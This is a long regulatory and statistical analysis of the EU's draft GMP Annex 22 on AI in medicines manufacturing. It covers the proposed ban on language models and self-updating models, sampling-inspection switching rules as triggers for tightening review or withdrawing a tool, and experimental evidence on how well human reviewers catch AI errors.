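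The draft would have required the client to describe the range of inputs in advance and, where relevant, divide it into subgroups. It suggests "geographical site" as one characteristic. Software could then have refused reports from any site outside the tested range. The client adopted a procedural version of this control, so using the tool at a new site now requires a formal change and an assessment.

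Counting results by site also takes little effort. If a tenth of deviations at other sites are high-risk, a run of 36 deviations without a high-risk one would happen by chance about 2% of the time, and a run of 48 about 0.6%. At 12 deviations a month, the pattern would stand out after three or four months. A packaging site may have fewer serious deviations, so the count is only a reason to reread the site's deviations.

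The draft largely leaves open how a company should respond when a model's performance declines. It sets no monitoring interval, no permitted drop in performance and no point at which the company must check more output or withdraw the tool. If a model misses its acceptance criteria during testing, the company must investigate and document the failure, but the section on daily use has no such requirement. The general GMP rules on deviations would still apply. A company would be wise to write its own triggers for extra checks or withdrawal into the monitoring procedure, since an inspector could reasonably ask what the monitoring is for.

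### Lighter testing in exchange for heavier review

A manufacturer may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision with the model's help. Clause 3.3 then requires the manufacturer to describe that person's responsibility and to monitor the person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the manufacturer should also keep records of the review. People may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the manufacturer tested the model.

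Bhandari calls this a trade, and thinks monitoring the people is the harder half because most teams have much more practice at testing software. Light testing also makes a later decline harder to recognise. Suppose a model found 48 of 50 defects in testing, or 96%. Its true rate could be from about 87% to 99%, so if it finds 90% a year later, nobody can tell whether it has got worse. If it had found 960 of 1,000 defects, the range would be about 95% to 97%, and a result of 90% from a similarly large sample would clearly be a decline.

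The reviewers' records can fill this gap. Reviewers who check every output and note each correction soon have more evidence than the original test provided. But as with the translation tool, their records leave out any errors they miss.

Read literally, the two clauses apply only when a company has chosen to test less, not when a thoroughly tested model later gets worse. But the same reasoning applies in both cases. Once a model's performance has dropped, the old test results no longer describe it, and the company knows roughly as little about it as if it had tested it lightly. This suggests, though the draft doesn't require it, that the company should return to full review until it has found the cause and retested the model.

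A company that already reviews every output has fewer ways to respond when the output gets worse. It can ask for deeper checks or add a second reviewer, but it can't increase the share of outputs that people check. It may next have to withdraw the AI, so it should keep the old process ready from the start.

ISPE wants clause 10.5 to be less strict. It argues that reviewing every output may discourage companies from using machine learning, and that automatic monitoring could alert experts to anomalies, who would then review only where necessary. This would save a lot of time when errors look unusual. It wouldn't have helped with the packaging site unless someone had monitored results by site.

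### The case for barring language models and self-updating models

Ib Alstrup, a Danish medicines inspector who leads the drafting of Annex 22, explained the concern about language models at a conference in December 2025. According to McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, he said that they produce confident but false statements and tend to produce an answer even when they lack the information. The article is a summary that the regulators have not checked.

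Repeatable behaviour makes it easier to watch for a decline. If a deterministic model changes its answer for even one stored image, something in the system has changed, whereas a single changed answer from a language model is much weaker evidence of that.

But repeatability is a poor basis for deciding which models to allow. A deterministic model can be wrong in the same way every time, as the deviation classifier may well have been. The draft would also bar some locally run language models that are repeatable. As Drapeau notes, drug companies already validate variable processes, such as tests that use living cells, by measuring the variation and setting limits on it.

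Drapeau thinks language models raise harder problems than variable output. A model's account of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer. The manufacturer also can't inspect the training data, so it can't prove that the data didn't include its test cases. If a fifth of the test cases were in the training data and the model got all of those right, but only 85% of the rest, it would score 88%.

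The last problem may be easier to manage than Drapeau suggests. The draft allows a company to collect its test data after the model's training has finished, and a deviation report written last month can't have been in the training data of a model released last year. The training data might have included older, nearly identical reports, but few outsiders would have had access to a factory's confidential records.

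The draft bars self-updating models because a model that learns every night could go through 30 versions in a month, of which the company would have tested only the first. The ban may restrict manufacturers less than it appears to, because they can still collect new data, retrain a copy of the model, test it and then replace the old version under change control. The draft would treat each version as a static model. Manufacturers do lose the ability to let a model adapt without testing it in between, but inspectors have good reason to object to untested changes.

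According to Potter, Kevin O'Donnell, an inspector at Ireland's medicines regulator, told a panel that AI models will very probably need updating over time, and that companies will have to revise their change management systems to handle those updates.

### The case for judging each use by its risk

Industry groups want regulators to consider what a model does and what could go wrong, whatever the technology. ISPE asked the drafters to allow language models and self-updating models in critical applications if the manufacturer evaluates them rigorously and justifies the risk. It also objected to classifying every use as either critical or non-critical, and suggested a graduated scale like the FDA's. *Application of AI in a GMP Manufacturing Environment* (2024), a position paper from the European drug industry federation EFPIA, had already proposed considering the context of use, how much control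 the AI has, and how much people take part in the decision.

This risk-based approach handles some cases better than the draft does. In the same investigation, a language model that searches old deviation reports for similar incidents has much less influence than one that decides the root cause. Under a risk-based rule, the company could use the search tool with moderate checks, whereas the draft would require it to argue first that the tool is non-critical.

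Industry's position has some tension, though, because ISPE wants both permission to use less predictable models and a looser clause on reviewing every output. A regulator could reasonably grant either request alone and still refuse to grant both.

The drafters are considering a compromise. Alstrup described three options: keep the ban, allow language models with human oversight, or allow them with technical guardrails. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, told O'Connell (2026) in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* that the drafters had to decide whether the text could focus on a model's impact instead of on whether it is deterministic. According to McGhee, the drafters may also replace "critical" with wording about high-impact errors that are hard to detect.

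EMA held an expert workshop on these questions on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was public, and the drafting group reviewed the evidence in private on the second. One question listed on the event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), was whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. Industry associations supplied the lead speakers for all six topics (EMA, *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop*, 2026), so the public session probably gave more weight to industry's view. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that the ban may not survive, but EMA hasn't said so.

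### How much human review can make up for

If the final text does allow language models in critical work, it will probably rely heavily on people to catch their mistakes. A simple calculation shows what that requires:

errors that get through = outputs × model's error rate × (1 − reviewers' catch rate)

Suppose a tool classifies 1,000 deviations a year and gets 2% wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, so two get through. If the tool's error rate rises to 6%, six get through. To bring the number back to two, the reviewers would have to catch about 97% of the errors. If they already check every output, they can't reach that rate by checking more outputs.

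The company would also need evidence that its reviewers are that good. It can mix known errors into their normal work and count how many they find. A reviewer who finds 29 out of 29 very probably has a true catch rate of at least 90%, because someone with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of finding them all. To show a rate of at least 97% with the same confidence, the reviewer would have to find 99 out of 99. Drapeau suggests testing for specific faults, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure, and repeating the test whenever the model's version or the task changes.

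Automation bias makes such catch rates hard to sustain, and for this reason Alstrup doubts that review works well on a large scale.

Even a careful reviewer cannot see some errors. Every classification from the packaging site looked plausible to the person who approved it. Suppose half of the 60 errors in the example are of this kind. One reviewer would catch 27 of the other 30 and miss 33 errors in total. A second, independent reviewer would reduce that only to about 30. The company would do better to have the second person compare a few months of results by site, product and type of incident.

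Human review is therefore a reasonable safeguard when a reviewer can recognise an error by comparing one output with its source and the company has measured how often its reviewers catch such errors, but it is a weak justification for using a model that the company couldn't otherwise test.

### Whether the EU AI Act adds duties

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, probably adds little for the tools discussed here. Its heaviest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk, such as AI in recruitment or certain medical devices, and its lists of these uses don't include medicines manufacturing as such. Cuatrecasas' *EFPIA statement on the use of AI* reports that the European pharmaceutical industry federation similarly argued, while the Act was still a proposal, that most uses of AI in developing medicines are not high-risk, though the federation has an obvious interest in that reading.

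A manufacturer that used AI to score its human reviewers might still have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, because the high-risk list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers. The Act's transparency rules may also apply to some companies that develop healthcare products with an AI component, according to RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act*. In June, EMA's data steering group asked Commission staff to work out what the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would mean for medicines once its final text was adopted.

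## Sampling-inspection rules as triggers for tighter review and withdrawal

Annex 22 leaves companies to decide how bad an AI tool's results must be before people check more of its output or stop using the tool. Factories that inspect goods by sample have had numerical rules for a similar decision for decades. Inspectors accept or reject each batch based on a sample. After a run of rejections, they must apply a stricter limit and, if the rejections continue, stop accepting goods by sample.

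The international version of these rules is ISO 2859-1, whose third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), replaced the 1999 text in January 2026. The US counterpart is ANSI/ASQ Z1.4. Its publisher, the American Society for Quality (ASQ, 2018), lists the 2003 text, reaffirmed in 2018, as current, and Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, reported plans to revise it. Both standards descend from a US military standard, whose 1989 version, *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (Department of Defense, 1989), sets out the rules in full.

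Medical regulators already use this method for goods. FDA, for example, bases its sampling of medical gloves on ISO 2859. The standard also covers records and administrative procedures, so it might cover a batch of coded safety reports. But no regulator or industry group seems to have proposed using the switching rules for AI output, so their use here is an illustration.

### A sampling plan for 1,000 outputs

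The team first chooses an acceptance quality limit (AQL), the worst average error rate it will tolerate over a long series of batches. It then looks up the sample size and the number of errors at which to reject a batch. Suppose the AQL is 1% and each batch contains 1,000 AI outputs. QCADVISOR's *Sample Size Table (ISO 2859-1)* (2023) gives a sample of 80 for batches of 501 to 1,200 at the usual inspection level.

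Under normal inspection, the team rejects the batch if three or more of the 80 outputs contain an error. Under tightened inspection, it still checks 80 outputs but rejects the batch if two or more contain an error. A factory may return a rejected batch to the supplier or check every item in it. The closest equivalent for AI is to review every output in the batch before anyone uses it. Tightened inspection therefore increases checking only because more batches fail.

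If 4% of outputs contain an error, the chances of finding zero, one or two in the sample are 3.8%, 12.7% and 20.9%. The batch therefore has about a 37% chance of passing normal inspection and a 17% chance of passing tightened inspection. The table gives the results for other error rates, assuming that reviewers recognise every error.

| Outputs with an error | Batches that pass normal inspection | Batches that pass tightened inspection | Errors that get through per batch, normal | Errors that get through per batch, tightened |
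|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 81% | 9 | 7 |
| 2% | 78% | 52% | 14 | 10 |
| 3% | 57% | 30% | 16 | 8 |
| 4% | 37% | 17% | 14 | 6 |

The last two columns are averages over all batches, including rejected ones, where full review removes the errors. Under normal inspection, more errors get through at 3% than at 4%, because at 4% the team rejects and corrects most batches. The average can't rise above about 16 errors per 1,000 outputs under normal inspection, or about 10 under tightened inspection, however bad the tool becomes.

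This protection depends on holding each batch until someone has read the sample. At 10,000 reports a month, a batch takes about three days to fill, which uses part of a 15-day reporting period but leaves time for review. The protection also depends on how many errors reviewers recognise. If they recognise only 80%, a batch with 4% errors has a 53% chance of passing normal inspection instead of 37%.

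The Department of Defense text says that a batch should, as far as possible, contain items of one type made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. For AI output, that suggests one task and one model version per batch, with a new series of batches after every update. The switching rules can't be applied to a one-off job, such as coding 800 old reports for a new database, because it has no series of batches. A separate part of the standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), has plans for such isolated batches.

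### The switching rules

Inspectors usually start with normal inspection and switch only when the results require or allow it. The rules below combine the 1989 military text with SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a chart of the ISO version.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two rejected batches among five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five accepted batches in a row |
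| Tightened to a stop | Five rejected batches in total during one period of tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced | A long run of good batches, with further conditions |
| Reduced to normal | One rejected batch, among other grounds |

Reduced inspection uses a smaller sample. The military text allows it after ten accepted batches in a row if the samples contained few enough errors in total, production is steady and the inspectors want to reduce their checks. ISO uses a switching score, which has to reach 30. In this plan, a batch adds three points if its sample contains no more than one error, and any worse result resets the score to zero, so the team needs ten such batches in a row. A tool with errors in 0.25% of outputs would reach 30 after about 11 batches on average, and one with errors in 1% after about 38.

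The team would then check 32 outputs instead of 80. Under the ISO plan, a batch with 4% errors would have about a 63% chance of passing, so the smaller sample makes a sudden drop in quality much harder to detect.

The 2026 edition adds an even lighter stage, in which inspectors accept some batches without checking them. Under the final draft, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), inspectors choose two batches in five at random to check, and only producers with a satisfactory quality system and effective controls qualify. A supplier that changes a hosted language model without notice would probably not qualify. If it were put on this stage anyway, the drug company could accept several batches from the new version before anyone read a sample.

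### One run of batches from normal review to withdrawal

In this illustration, the tool's error rate jumps from 1% to 4% at the start of batch 4.

| Batch | Inspection | Errors in 80 | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 1 | Accept | |
| 2 | Normal | 0 | Accept | |
| 3 | Normal | 2 | Accept | |
| 4 | Normal | 4 | Reject | Full review of the batch |
| 5 | Normal | 2 | Accept | |
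| 6 | Normal | 3 | Reject | Second rejection in three batches, so tightened inspection begins |
| 7 | Tightened | 3 | Reject | First rejection under tightened inspection |
| 8 | Tightened | 1 | Accept | |
| 9 | Tightened | 4 | Reject | Second |
| 10 | Tightened | 2 | Reject | Third |
| 11 | Tightened | 5 | Reject | Fourth |
| 12 | Tightened | 3 | Reject | Fifth, so the team stops using the tool |

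Batch 10 would have passed under normal inspection. Batches 5 and 8 passed even though the tool had already got worse, and each probably contains about 37 errors among the 920 outputs that nobody read. Those two batches are the obvious place to start the lookback.

The run is typical. At a steady 4% error rate, tightened inspection begins after about three batches on average, and the stop comes about six batches later. At 10,000 outputs a month, reaching the stop takes about four weeks. At a 2% error rate, it takes about 26 batches, or more than two and a half months. If the error rate stays at 1% and the team doesn't use reduced inspection, chance alone leads to tightened inspection about once in 145 batches and to a stop about once in 1,300.

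An older version of the rules, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), called for a stop only after ten batches in a row under tightened inspection. Brown and Rutemiller (1974), in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes*, calculated that at a steady 4% error rate, inspectors using this plan would reject 77.7% of batches and stop after about 13. Rejection limits of three and two errors reproduce both figures, which helps check the limits used here. The newer rule stops about four batches sooner.

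Under the standards, the stop ends acceptance by sampling until someone corrects the cause. A company could comply by keeping the AI tool and reviewing every output, or by withdrawing the tool and returning to the old process. It should choose which before the tool goes into use.

After the correction, inspection resumes at the tightened stage. *MIL-STD-1916*, a later US military sampling standard, has the same restart rule. A tool repaired only to the 1% limit has about a 12% chance of another stop before it returns to normal inspection. For a tool repaired to 0.5%, the chance is about 0.1%. A company could reasonably withdraw a tool permanently after a second stop within 50 batches, since a properly repaired tool would rarely be stopped again that soon.

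Rejecting manufactured goods also pushes the supplier to improve, because it costs the supplier money. When a batch of AI outputs is rejected, the drug company usually does the full review itself and bears the cost. Including full reviews, the team reads an average of about 123 outputs per batch at a 1% error rate under normal inspection, and about 848 at a 4% error rate under tightened inspection. A contract that makes the vendor pay for part of that reading would restore some of the pressure to improve.

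### Why relaxing review should be harder than tightening it

One accepted batch is weak evidence that a tool has recovered. A tool with a 2% error rate, twice the limit, still has a 52% chance of passing tightened inspection on any one batch. If the rule for returning to normal inspection mirrored the tightening rule and required only two accepted batches out of five, this tool would return to normal within five batches 84% of the time. It would pass five batches in a row only about 4% of the time. A tool with a 0.5% error rate has a 73% chance of passing all five at the first attempt.

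By contrast, two rejections in five batches are strong evidence of a problem. They occur in about 2% of sets of five batches when the error rate is 1%, and in about 93% when it is 4%.

The two mistakes also have different consequences. If the team keeps a good tool with a 1% error rate under tightened inspection for too long, the team rejects 19% of batches instead of 5%. That adds about 133 outputs to read per batch, or 11 hours at five minutes each. If the team returns a tool with a 4% error rate to normal inspection too early, about eight more errors per batch get through. Eleven hours of reading may be too much to prevent eight spelling mistakes, but it is easy to justify if the errors could delay reports of deaths.

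People also have a motive to relax review, since reviewers want to clear their backlog and the manager who bought the tool wants it to save time. The military text partly addresses this by requiring the move to tightened inspection but leaving the move to reduced inspection optional. The counting rules don't require that the cause be found and corrected, so a team using AI should add that condition, as with the seriousness classifier.

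The standards start with normal inspection, but a new AI tool should start under the heavier review that CIOMS advises. The company can move to samples of 80 once full review has shown an error rate well below 1%.

### When errors cluster

AI errors often come in groups. For example, all 40 errors in a batch might be in the 100 reports from one partner. The sampling arithmetic still holds if the team picks its 80 outputs at random from the whole batch, because each output has the same chance of selection. But if a reviewer takes the first 80 outputs in the queue and the partner's reports arrive last, the sample will contain none of the errors.

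Errors that cluster in time are a more serious problem. Suppose one partner sends all its reports at the end of each month, so every tenth batch has 10% errors and the rest have almost none. The team would reject the bad batch 99% of the time, but two rejections would never fall within five batches, so the switching rules would leave the team on normal inspection indefinitely even though the same fault returned every month.

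ISO's final draft avoids part of this problem by applying the rules separately to each producer and each production process. A drug company could similarly run a separate series for each language, partner or type of document. Reviewers would have to read more, because small batches need proportionally larger samples. The team should also look for a cause after every rejected batch, even if the count never reaches two in five. It would then find the monthly pattern after two or three bad batches.

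### When errors differ in gravity

The plan above treats a wrong drug name and a clumsy sentence as one error each. The military standard doesn't. It sorts defects into critical, major and minor classes, allows a different AQL for each and applies the switching rules to each class separately. The same sample of 80 can serve all three classes of AI error:

| Class | Example | Reject the batch under normal inspection | Reject the batch under tightened inspection |
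|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A death labelled non-serious | At 1 error | At 1 error |
| Major (AQL 1%) | A wrong date for the start of symptoms | At 3 | At 2 |
| Minor (AQL 4%) | Awkward wording that leaves the meaning intact | At 8 | At 6 |

A team could instead set one limit for a weighted total. This is simpler to chart but has the weakness seen earlier with the language model's corrections. With the same points as in that example and a limit of 15, a batch with one death labelled non-serious and four minor errors would pass at 14 points, while a batch with 16 minor errors would fail. A weighted total is a reasonable measure of how much correction work the tool creates, but it shouldn't replace the separate limits.

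The Department of Defense's 1963 text lets the buyer require a check of every item for critical defects and reject a batch as soon as one turns up. An AI team can go further and, after a single critical error, have people review every output until they know the cause.

This trigger suits only errors that are normally very rare. In the earlier language-model example, reviewers made 20 critical corrections per 1,000 cases before the supplier's update. If each was in a different case, a sample of 80 cases would contain at least one about 80% of the time, and the team would be stopped almost all the time. A person should check such a tool's critical fields in every case, because raising the limit until the alarms stop would only hide the problem.

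A sample of 80 will also usually miss rare critical errors. If one output in 1,000 has such an error, 92% of samples will contain none. The single-error trigger should therefore apply however the error is found, whether by the sample, an automatic drug-name check or a doctor's complaint.

The team also needs a rule for ending full review if it never finds the cause of an error. If people review 3,000 outputs in a row and find no further critical error, the true rate is very probably below 0.1%. At 10,000 outputs a month, reviewing 3,000 takes about nine days. A company that can't tolerate even one critical error in 1,000 outputs would need a longer run or have to keep reviewing every output.

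### Harm while the team is still counting

Nine batches is a long wait if errors can hurt patients. At a 4% error rate, about 80 errors get through before the stop. At 2%, about 320 get through, because the tool stays in use longer and more of its batches pass. Even a tool at the 1% limit lets through about nine errors per batch, so some of these would have occurred anyway.

The team can reduce the harm by starting full review of all new output after the first rejected batch and continuing while it looks for the cause. On average, about 22 errors get through before the first rejection at a 4% error rate, and about 67 at 2%. At a 1% error rate, the rule also causes a false alarm about once in 21 batches, or roughly every two months.

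The team can end most false alarms quickly, because full review of the rejected batch provides better evidence than the sample did. The batch's 920 unsampled outputs should contain about nine errors if the tool's error rate is 1%, and about 37 if it is 4%. If the team sets a second trigger at 18 errors in these outputs, a tool with a 1% error rate will reach it less than 1% of the time, and a tool with a 4% error rate more than 99% of the time. In the run above, the team would have recognised the decline at batch 4 and could have withdrawn the tool then instead of at batch 12.

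A tool with a 2% error rate would reach 18 errors only a little more than half the time, so the slower counting rules are still useful for catching modest declines that this threshold misses. A cumulative-sum chart of the error counts, like the one for the vial camera, could also help because it uses the number of errors in each sample, not just whether the batch passed.

### Numerical triggers published for AI

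No company or industry group appears to have published a numerical trigger for tightening review of an AI tool in GxP work or withdrawing the tool. CIOMS, FDA's draft guidance and Annex 22 all leave companies to set the numbers. CIOMS's examples include performance figures but don't tie them to any action. For instance, the translation tool has a correction rate of under 10%, but the company isn't committed to doing anything if the rate rises to 15%.

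The sampling standards are more specific. They fix how many items to check, how many errors are too many, how many failures trigger action and what inspectors must then do. A company could copy that structure without copying every number. The numbers are conventions, as the military showed when it changed its rule from ten batches under tightened inspection to five rejections. An AI team with a 15-day deadline may well want numbers that trigger action sooner.

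Using a recognised standard would also help the company explain its sample size to an inspector, but the company would still have to justify the 1% limit.

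## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

The sampling rules work only if reviewers recognise errors. Experiments show that people often don't, and that they tend to do worse when errors are rare, as they usually are with a good AI tool. Most of this evidence comes from laboratories and hospitals. CIOMS notes limited experience of testing people and AI as a team in pharmacovigilance, so drug companies have to rely on findings from other fields or test their own reviewers.

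### Rare targets in the laboratory

CIOMS bases its warning about very rare errors on laboratory experiments by Rich and colleagues (2008). Volunteers searched a screen for a simple target and missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect. They seemed to stop looking too early when the target was hard to pick out, and to give the wrong response when it was easy. A forced delay before answering removed the effect in the easy search but not in the hard one. Checking a drafted narrative against a long hospital record is probably closer to the hard search, so a minimum reading time per case may not help much.

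According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of displays or fewer. It also reports miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although rarity is probably not their only cause.

*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people answer faster when targets are rare, but miss far fewer of them if they can correct an answer they have just given. A company could test this cheaply by letting reviewers reopen a case within a few minutes of approving it.

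Finding a letter on a screen is much simpler than checking a safety report. The effect probably has the same direction for reviewers of AI output, but the percentages may differ.

### Professionals in medicine

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. This is automation bias, and it means that a person checking an AI tool's output can be less reliable than the same person doing the job without it.

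The review adds that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI answers more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify. Showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer. Making answers easier to verify may work better. CIOMS suggests that companies may prefer links to the passages a language model used over the model's own explanation of its reasoning.

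Experienced readers also miss errors in text. Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups in a set of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and a group of less senior specialists and trainees caught 80.0%, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. As with other planted errors, the rates may differ for a language model's own mistakes.

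Human review works better than this when errors are common. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer who finds a serious mistake in most notes has good reason to keep looking. The paper also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find.

### What one drug company measured

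The closest evidence from pharmaceutical work comes from Bayer's French pharmacovigilance team, which writes to patients and health professionals for more details about reported side effects. Benaïche, Billaut-Laden and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist*, timed three employees on 122 cases. The employees drafted the letters without AI for nine weeks. For an equivalent second period, they checked and corrected first drafts written by MyGenAssist, an internal tool based on GPT-4 Turbo.

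The average time per case fell from 22.3 to 17.0 minutes. The estimated reduction was 23.3% after adjusting for the employee, the type of recipient and the number of questions. Recipients replied in 20 of 48 cases (42%) without the tool and 27 of 74 (36%) with it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few cases the true change could be anything from a fall of about 23 percentage points to a rise of about 13. This is therefore weak evidence that the letters were as good as before.

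All three employees worked without the tool first and with it second, so this was not a true crossover study, despite its title. In a true crossover, some of them would have started with the tool. One of the three was a newcomer, who would probably have become faster even without the tool.

Benaïche and colleagues deliberately didn't assess the quality of the drafts, because a person had to check every letter before sending it. That is reasonable for a study of efficiency, but it means the study doesn't show how many errors the tool made or how many the employees caught. The researchers timed whole cases, so we can't tell whether employees saved time by typing less or by reading less carefully. The longest cases took 38 minutes without the tool and 25 with it, which fits either explanation.

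### How missed errors hide a decline

Reviewers' corrections measure the tool and the reviewers together:

recorded error rate = true error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

If the true error rate is 4% and reviewers catch 70% of errors, they record a rate of 2.8% on average, so a trigger set at 3% may not go off. With 1,000 outputs under full review, the chance of recording at least 30 errors is about 38%, compared with 96% if reviewers caught every error. Checking more outputs makes a missed trigger more likely. With 10,000, the chance of reaching 3% drops to about 12%, because the recorded rate varies less around 2.8%.

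The table shows how the same tool can look very different depending on who checks it. The figures are illustrative and assume full review.

| Situation | True error rate | Errors caught | Recorded error rate | Errors that get through per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 2% | 90% | 1.8% | 2 |
| The tool gets worse | 4% | 90% | 3.6% | 4 |
| The tool gets worse and reviewers are less careful | 4% | 70% | 2.8% | 12 |
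| The tool gets worse and reviewers are much less careful | 4% | 45% | 1.8% | 22 |

In the last row, the recorded rate is the same as in a normal month, but 11 times as many errors get through.

The team can correct for this if it knows the catch rate. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, the team should set the trigger at a recorded rate of 2.1% to respond to a true rate of 3%. But the catch rate is an estimate. If reviewers found 35 of 50 known errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 56% and 81%, and a recorded rate of 2.8% would then mean a true rate between 3.5% and 5%. That whole range is above the 3% limit, so the team could act without a more precise estimate.

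Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as a tool improves and errors become rarer, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. The recorded error rate would then fall faster than the true rate, so a company that relaxes its review based on those records may do so too soon.

### Planting known errors

The most direct way to learn the catch rate is to plant known errors in reviewers' work, as described for Annex 22. Airports already do this. Many countries require a system that projects a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and immediately tells the screener it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

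A drug company could set a similar trigger for its reviewers. Suppose it plants 20 errors a month and investigates if the team misses five or more. A team that normally catches 90% would set off a false alarm in about 4% of months, and a team that had fallen to 70% would set off the alarm in 76% of months. At five minutes per output, the test takes less than two hours a month.

Planted errors may also make people better at finding real ones. In one of Becker and colleagues' laboratory experiments, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Adding displays with known targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at letters that resembled the targets planted most often, but didn't inspect more letters.

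Reproducing this benefit in a safety department would take a lot of reviewer time. The planted displays raised the share of displays that contained a target from 20% to 40%. A team with 10 real errors in 1,000 outputs would have to add about 650 outputs with planted errors to reach 40%, which would add 54 hours of reading. Planting fewer might help somewhat, but planting is easier to justify for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it.

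In another of the experiments, planting targets of only one type did not make people better at finding the other type. A team that plants only wrong drug names might therefore train its reviewers to look for those, and then overestimate how many omissions they catch. It would be better to plant errors of each type that matters, including omissions such as a deleted hospital stay, and to count each type separately.

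Reviewers can also mistake correct output for errors. The article on individual differences reports that bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. CIOMS warns about confirmation bias and wants reviewers to stay open to an unexpected output being right. Reviewers who have just heard that a tool is failing may start to "correct" good output, so the team should also count how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one.

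A planted case must never reach the safety database, where an invented death could distort a real analysis. The software should give each planted case a marker the reviewer can't see, remove the case automatically after the review, and keep a log that someone checks.

### Reviewing before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who form their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer can't defer to it while doing so. None of the experiments above compared this arrangement with ordinary review, but the study of 223 health professionals gives a good reason to try it, because participants did worse with wrong advice than with no advice.

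Hiding the software's answer from reviewers adds almost no review time when the answer is a simple label. In the seriousness example, a specialist takes about five minutes to read a report whether or not the label is shown. When the tool gets worse and people have to read every report anyway, the company can also mix the reports labelled serious with those labelled non-serious. After the decline, 30% of the reports in the mixed pile are serious, compared with 3.5% in the non-serious pile alone. If the laboratory findings apply to text, reviewers should miss fewer serious cases in the mixed pile, and the company doesn't have to plant any serious cases to get this effect.

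Hiding a drafted narrative takes much more time because the reviewer has to write one. If a language model saves 20 minutes per case, as in CIOMS's example, doing 100 of 1,000 monthly cases without it loses about 33 of the 333 hours it would save. As a compromise, reviewers could enter only the drug, event, outcome and key dates before seeing the draft. At three minutes a case, this takes 50 hours a month for all 1,000 cases and covers the fields where an error could do the most harm.

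The system should store both the reviewer's first answer and the final one. If reviewers often switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, that is direct evidence of automation bias. The company can then have a second specialist settle disagreements between the reviewer and the AI instead of letting the reviewer defer.

### Second reviewers

Two reviewers who each independently catch 70% of errors would together catch 91%, but laboratory results for pairs are mixed. Becker and colleagues report that pairs of searchers reduced the low-prevalence effect in one experiment but not in another. When pairs don't help, it may be because each person relies on the other. A company can reduce this risk by not telling the second reviewer what the first decided, or by not telling the first which cases will get a second reading.

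The second reading also finds fewer errors per hour. In the seriousness example, 240 of the 6,890 reports are missed serious cases. A first reviewer who catches 70% finds 168 of them in 574 hours, or one every 3.4 hours. A second reviewer finds about 50 of the remaining 72, or one every 11 hours. That may be worth the time for possible deaths, but for most errors the company would do better to limit second readings to difficult cases and a random sample.

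An AI system can be a much faster second reviewer. In the test on radiology reports, GPT-4 caught 82.7% of errors, about as many as the less senior doctors, and took 3.5 seconds per report, compared with 25.1 seconds for the fastest human. In a newer study from psychology, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 published papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

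All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which are also hard for people to find. Adding more AI reviewers may therefore do little to catch omissions. It also means reading every system's false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. A checklist of what the source document should contain, such as every hospital stay and every drug, may work better because the reviewer then knows what to look for.

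### Limits on workload and rotation

Reviewers may miss rare errors largely because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of displays for some people and on 50% for others. After one in four displays, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

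The finding depends on people reporting their own thoughts honestly, and the experiment didn't test breaks or shorter shifts. It still makes limits on continuous review a sensible precaution. Forcing people to respond more slowly is less promising, because it was one of several remedies that failed in the experiments that the article on individual differences describes.

A company can set its own limit on review time by planting errors and tracking how many reviewers catch. If they catch 27 of 30 in the first two hours of a shift but only 19 of 30 after the fourth hour, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and four hours would be a reasonable maximum.

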